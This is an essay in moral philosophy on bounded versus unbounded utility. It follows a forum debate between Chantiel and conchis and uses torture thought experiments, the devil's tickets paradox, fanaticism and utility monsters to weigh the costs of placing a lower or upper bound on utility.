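In the discussion under *A system of infinite ethics*, conchis objected that this is morally perverse. Suppose a speck of dust in the eye lowers a comfortable person's utility by a billionth of a unit, and a million other people already face 2500 years of torture each. If we add utilities across people, torturing each of the million for another 50 years lowers the total by less than half as much as the speck does. The same holds for any number of victims, provided the torture they already face is long enough.

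Chantiel accepted that this could happen in principle, but only to people whose lives were already so bad that 50 more years made almost no difference to their satisfaction. Conchis replied that 50 years of torture are terrible for anyone's satisfaction. On this view, the loss looks small only because a bounded function compresses an unbounded scale. Conchis would withdraw the objection if satisfaction itself had a lower limit. If satisfaction has no such limit, someone who insists on bounded utility must at some point stop caring about awful things to have well-defined expectations.

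Chantiel answered with a series of trades in which you face a one-half chance of unimaginably long torture and otherwise will live an ordinary life. You can shorten the torture by 50 years if you accept a speck of dust in your eye in the ordinary life. If 50 years of torture are always worse than a speck, you should agree every time the offer is repeated. Once your eyes can hold no more dust, you can accept a barely noticeable back pain for another 50 years, then slightly more pain with each further trade. In the end the ordinary life is full of pain, while the torture is shorter by a negligible fraction. Chantiel would much rather keep the chance of a decent life.

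For an agent that considers every year of torture equally bad, however, these trades are well worth making. Even if the discomforts added up to something as bad as an eighty-year life of torture, two trades would make up for them, because they remove 100 years from an equally likely sentence. Ten million trades remove 500 million years. Anyone who still rejects them must think that the value of removing those years depends on how many remain. conchis disputes this, so the example will mainly persuade people who already find that dependence plausible.

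Conchis was not persuaded, and added that one person's distaste for the result, even if reasonable, does not bind everyone. To answer the objection, Chantiel would have to show that no rational agent could prefer the trades, or else override some rational preferences when weighing people's interests against each other. Chantiel conceded that a few consistent agents might want the trades, and introduced the infinitesimal scores described earlier to accommodate them. Those agents have no positive risk threshold, so the concession gives up much of what the bound was for.

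### Welfare and utility

The dispute depends on a distinction between welfare, meaning how well or badly a life goes for the person living it, and the utility whose expectation guides choices. An agent might hold that each year of torture reduces welfare by the same amount, without limit, and still assign t years of torture a utility of 2^(−t/50) when choosing between lotteries.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe such an agent as risk-seeking about value. Suppose it faces 100 years of torture, which has a utility of 0.25. It would accept a 75% risk of any finite sentence, even a billion years, for a 25% chance of escaping torture. If a billion years is ten million times as bad as a hundred, the gamble is astonishing. But if welfare levels off in the same way as the agent's utility, a billion years is only a third worse than a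 hundred, measured from no torture, and the gamble is reasonable.

The agent makes the same choices between lotteries whether or not its welfare has a lower limit, so those choices cannot show whether the limit exists. Chantiel defines satisfaction by those choices, so under that definition the two cases do not differ. Anyone who thinks, like conchis, that welfare is more than preference needs other evidence about how bad the later years are.

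Separating welfare from utility causes a further problem when an agent decides for several people. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) shows that if the value of an outcome is the sum of its value for each person, bounded theories can recommend prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. For example, suppose that when two people suffer a total of T years of torture, the utility is 2^(−T/50). In one prospect, a coin toss decides which of them suffers 50 years, so the total is certain to be 50 and the utility is 0.5. In another, the coin decides whether both suffer 60 years or neither suffers at all, which has an expected utility of about 0.59. The agent chooses the second prospect, although each person has the same chance of being tortured as in the first and would be tortured for longer.

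Applying the bounded function to each person separately and then adding the results avoids this mistake. But if the number of people is unbounded, the sum is too, so the difficulties of unbounded utility return. Chantiel's theory takes an expectation over the people one might turn out to be, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

### The devil's tickets

A story in Beckstead and Thomas's paper shows why it is hard to avoid neglecting vast harms without letting tiny probabilities of them dominate. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks excellent. The man dies that night, after 50,000 exchanges have left him with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10^50,000 years.

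Beckstead and Thomas point out that a similar problem arises for suffering. If the tickets give years of torture, each one seems worse than the last, because the torture lasts ten times as long and is almost as likely. The table shows the first five tickets for an agent with utility 2^(−t/50).

| Years of torture | Probability | Expected loss of utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.129 |
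| 100 | 0.998 | 0.749 |
| 1000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

This agent would rather have the 10,000-year ticket than the 1,000-year one, to reduce its risk of torture by a tenth of a percentage point. Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of preference negative timidity. An agent that considers every year equally bad finds each ticket worse than the one before. If its preferences are transitive, it will choose a year of torture for certain over a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of the longest sentence, which is negative recklessness. The only other option is to deny transitivity, so that each ticket can be worse than the one before without the final ticket being worse than the first.

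For agents that maximise expected utility, negative timidity requires utility to have a lower bound, and negative recklessness requires it to have none. Beckstead and Thomas find both views hard to accept, but are especially sceptical of a lower bound on value, because additional years of a bad life do not seem less bad than earlier ones.

Ignoring small probabilities does not solve the problem. Beckstead and Thomas consider a careful version of this idea, which uses the extreme tails of a lottery only to break ties. If the cutoff is one in a million, the agent would rather face 10⁸⁰ years of torture with a probability just below the cutoff than one day of torture with a probability just above it. Bounded utility at least avoids this sudden jump at the cutoff.

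### Long shots and distant events

Tiny probabilities can still dominate an agent's choices when it is already near a lower bound on utility, even though one attraction of such a bound is that it limits their influence. Suppose an agent whose utility is 2^(−t/50) for t years of torture is certain to suffer 1000 years, and someone offers it a one-in-two-million chance of immediate release. If the release fails, the sentence will be 50 years longer. The chance of release adds about 0.0000005 to the agent's expected utility and the risk of extra years subtracts slightly less, so the agent accepts.

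Bounded utility can also make choices depend on events that nobody can affect. Suppose a government wants as little torture as possible in the whole of history, and gives a total of T years a utility of 2^(−T/50). It is 99.9% sure that the past contained 1000 years of torture, but there is a 0.1% chance that the records are forgeries and there was none. One policy will prevent 50 years of torture if the records are genuine. Another will prevent one month of torture if they are forgeries. The government prefers the second policy, which has more than twice the expected benefit, because if the records are genuine, history is already so bad that another 50 years of torture barely lowers utility.

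Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example about a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a hidden, terrible past. "Fanaticism" is the view that we should give tiny probabilities unlimited weight. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) lists dependence on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt, among the drawbacks of rejecting this view, which he considers highly plausible by comparison. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) states the version for bad outcomes: for every bad outcome, there is a disaster so extreme that even a tiny chance of it is worse.

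Fanaticism has its own drawbacks. Unbounded utility makes some infinite lotteries worse than all their outcomes, and Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises for reckless agents in general, even if they do not maximise expected utility. They also show that reckless agents become obsessed with infinity. Suppose an agent would rather suffer 100 years of torture than run a one-in-a-trillion risk of some much longer finite sentence. Endless torture is worse than that sentence, so the same risk of endless torture is also worse than the 100 years. The argument still works if the 100 years is replaced by any other finite period, and the risk by any other positive probability. Unless the agent is certain that the risk of endless torture is zero, it will therefore accept any finite amount of torture to remove that risk.

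Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our intuitions about such cases may be unreliable, because nobody can properly imagine numbers this large. This caution weakens both the complaint that recklessness is absurd and Chantiel's appeal to how we feel about a sentence too long to imagine.

### Is there a moderate position?

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that common sense is right to reject fanaticism. According to Barrett, some recent arguments for fanaticism are a problem only for the less plausible moderate views, and others are just as much a problem for fanatics.

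But Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that one natural form of moderation, the fully general intuition against fanaticism, conflicts with three very plausible principles: preferences must not be circular, getting a better outcome for sure must be preferable to getting a worse one for sure, and it must always be possible to make an outcome better or worse.

Suppose an agent will always accept a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of a longer sentence of torture, however long, in exchange for taking a year off every possible sentence. It starts with 100 years for certain. It trades this for a 1% risk of 399 years and otherwise 99, then for a 2% risk of 398 years and otherwise 98, and so on. After 100 trades it faces 300 years for certain. It preferred each new prospect to the previous one, yet it obviously prefers 100 years to 300, so its preferences are circular. A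 smaller increase in risk, such as one in a billion, only makes the series longer.

An agent with utility 2^(−t/50) avoids this cycle. It accepts the first 29 exchanges and refuses the 30th, because by then a 1% greater risk of the long sentence matters more than a year off both sentences. A lower bound therefore limits how much a small risk can matter when the alternative is a certain, fixed outcome. It does not guarantee that a fixed benefit always outweighs a small change in probability, and no consistent preferences could guarantee that if there is always a worse outcome.

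In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends an intermediate view on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. On such a view, bounded utility could be rational without being required. This fits conchis's point that some rational agents might accept Chantiel's trades. It also means that a government cannot determine which attitude to take from rationality alone when the people it serves disagree.

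### Scoring everyone from 0 to 1

Chantiel also wanted bounds because they limit the claims of utility monsters. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, quotes Robert Nozick's description of beings who gain far more utility from any sacrifice of other people than those people lose. If we ought to maximise total utility, we should apparently sacrifice everyone to such a monster. Derek Parfit replied that we cannot imagine the monster's life, which would have to be millions of times as good as anyone's we know. Barta answers that a moral theory has to deal with possible beings as well as actual ones.

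Chantiel's scale runs from 0 for each person's worst outcome to 1 for their best, so nobody can gain more than 1. Raising a monster from its worst outcome to its best therefore cannot justify moving even two other people from their best to their worst. The scale requires finite bounds at both ends because its unit is the distance between them.

The monster's appetite also matters less if utility is bounded. Barta distinguishes monsters by how their utility grows as they receive more goods. If it keeps growing at a high constant rate, the monster always has the strongest claim. If it levels off, the monster has priority only until the next unit of goods would benefit someone else as much. A bound rules out endless constant growth, so other people eventually get a share.

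Chantiel admitted that a monster could still win if everyone else had little at stake. People can have little at stake on this scale because they are already close to the bottom, so the bounds protect comfortable people from the monster much better than they protect people who are already suffering terribly. If two million people each face 1000 years of torture and have the utility function 2^(−t/50), where t is the number of years, another 50 years for all of them lowers total utility by about 0.95. Raising one monster's utility from 0 to 1 would justify the extra torture.

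The common unit can also be criticized as arbitrary. Barta reports that Daniel Hausman objected in 1995 that comparing utility differences is arbitrary, so utility monsters are impossible with ordinal utility and remain impossible with cardinal utility. Choices between lotteries give meaning to one person's utility differences but do not show how they compare with anyone else's, so scoring everyone from 0 to 1 only stipulates the comparison.

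The stipulation has odd effects. Suppose Ann and Ben are in pain, and there is one dose of a painkiller that would give either of them their best possible outcome. Ann would accept at most a 1% risk of her worst outcome to get it, and Ben would accept up to 50%. Without the painkiller, Ann's score is therefore 0.99 and Ben's is 0.5. The dose would raise Ann's score by 0.01 and Ben's by 0.5, so Ben gets it. Yet Ann's pain may be just as bad as Ben's. She may be more cautious, or her worst outcome may be worse than his. If she comes to think some other outcome would be even worse, her claim to the painkiller weakens further.

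Conchis said that using individual attitudes to risk to decide trade-offs between people had never seemed especially well justified. A defender of the method could appeal to a moral principle of fairness, that everyone's full range of outcomes deserves equal weight, but nothing in Ann's or Ben's preferences supports that principle.

### Would an upper bound be enough?

Conchis suggested keeping only the upper bound. Nozick's monster is objectionable because it takes from people who are worse off to increase its own enormous gains, and an upper bound limits those gains without requiring us to neglect severe suffering. Chantiel replied with a monster whose satisfaction drops by a vast amount for every second that someone on Earth is not being tortured. With no lower bound, maximising total satisfaction would require torturing everyone.

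Conchis thought that the monster's sadism distracted from the real issue, which is whether we should ever stop caring about a victim's further suffering. Without a lower bound, anyone can become a "negative utility monster" if tortured for long enough. Suppose good lives have utilities between 0 and 1, and each year of torture lowers utility by 1. Shortening one prisoner's million-year sentence by 50 years is worth 50, which would justify reducing 49 people from the best possible life to a life worth 0. With the bounded function 2^(−t/50), shortening the sentence by the same amount would be worth almost nothing, and a speck of dust in one person's eye could outweigh it.

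Many people will find it less disturbing to give priority to the prisoner than to Nozick's monster. The prisoner's claim comes from how badly off he is, and it ends once he is free. But an upper bound alone does not stop tiny risks of vast suffering from dominating choices, and as Chantiel pointed out, expected utility can still be minus infinity or undefined. With no lower bound, there is also no finite range to set equal to 1, so any comparison between the prisoner and the 49 people needs a unit that does not come from their preferences.
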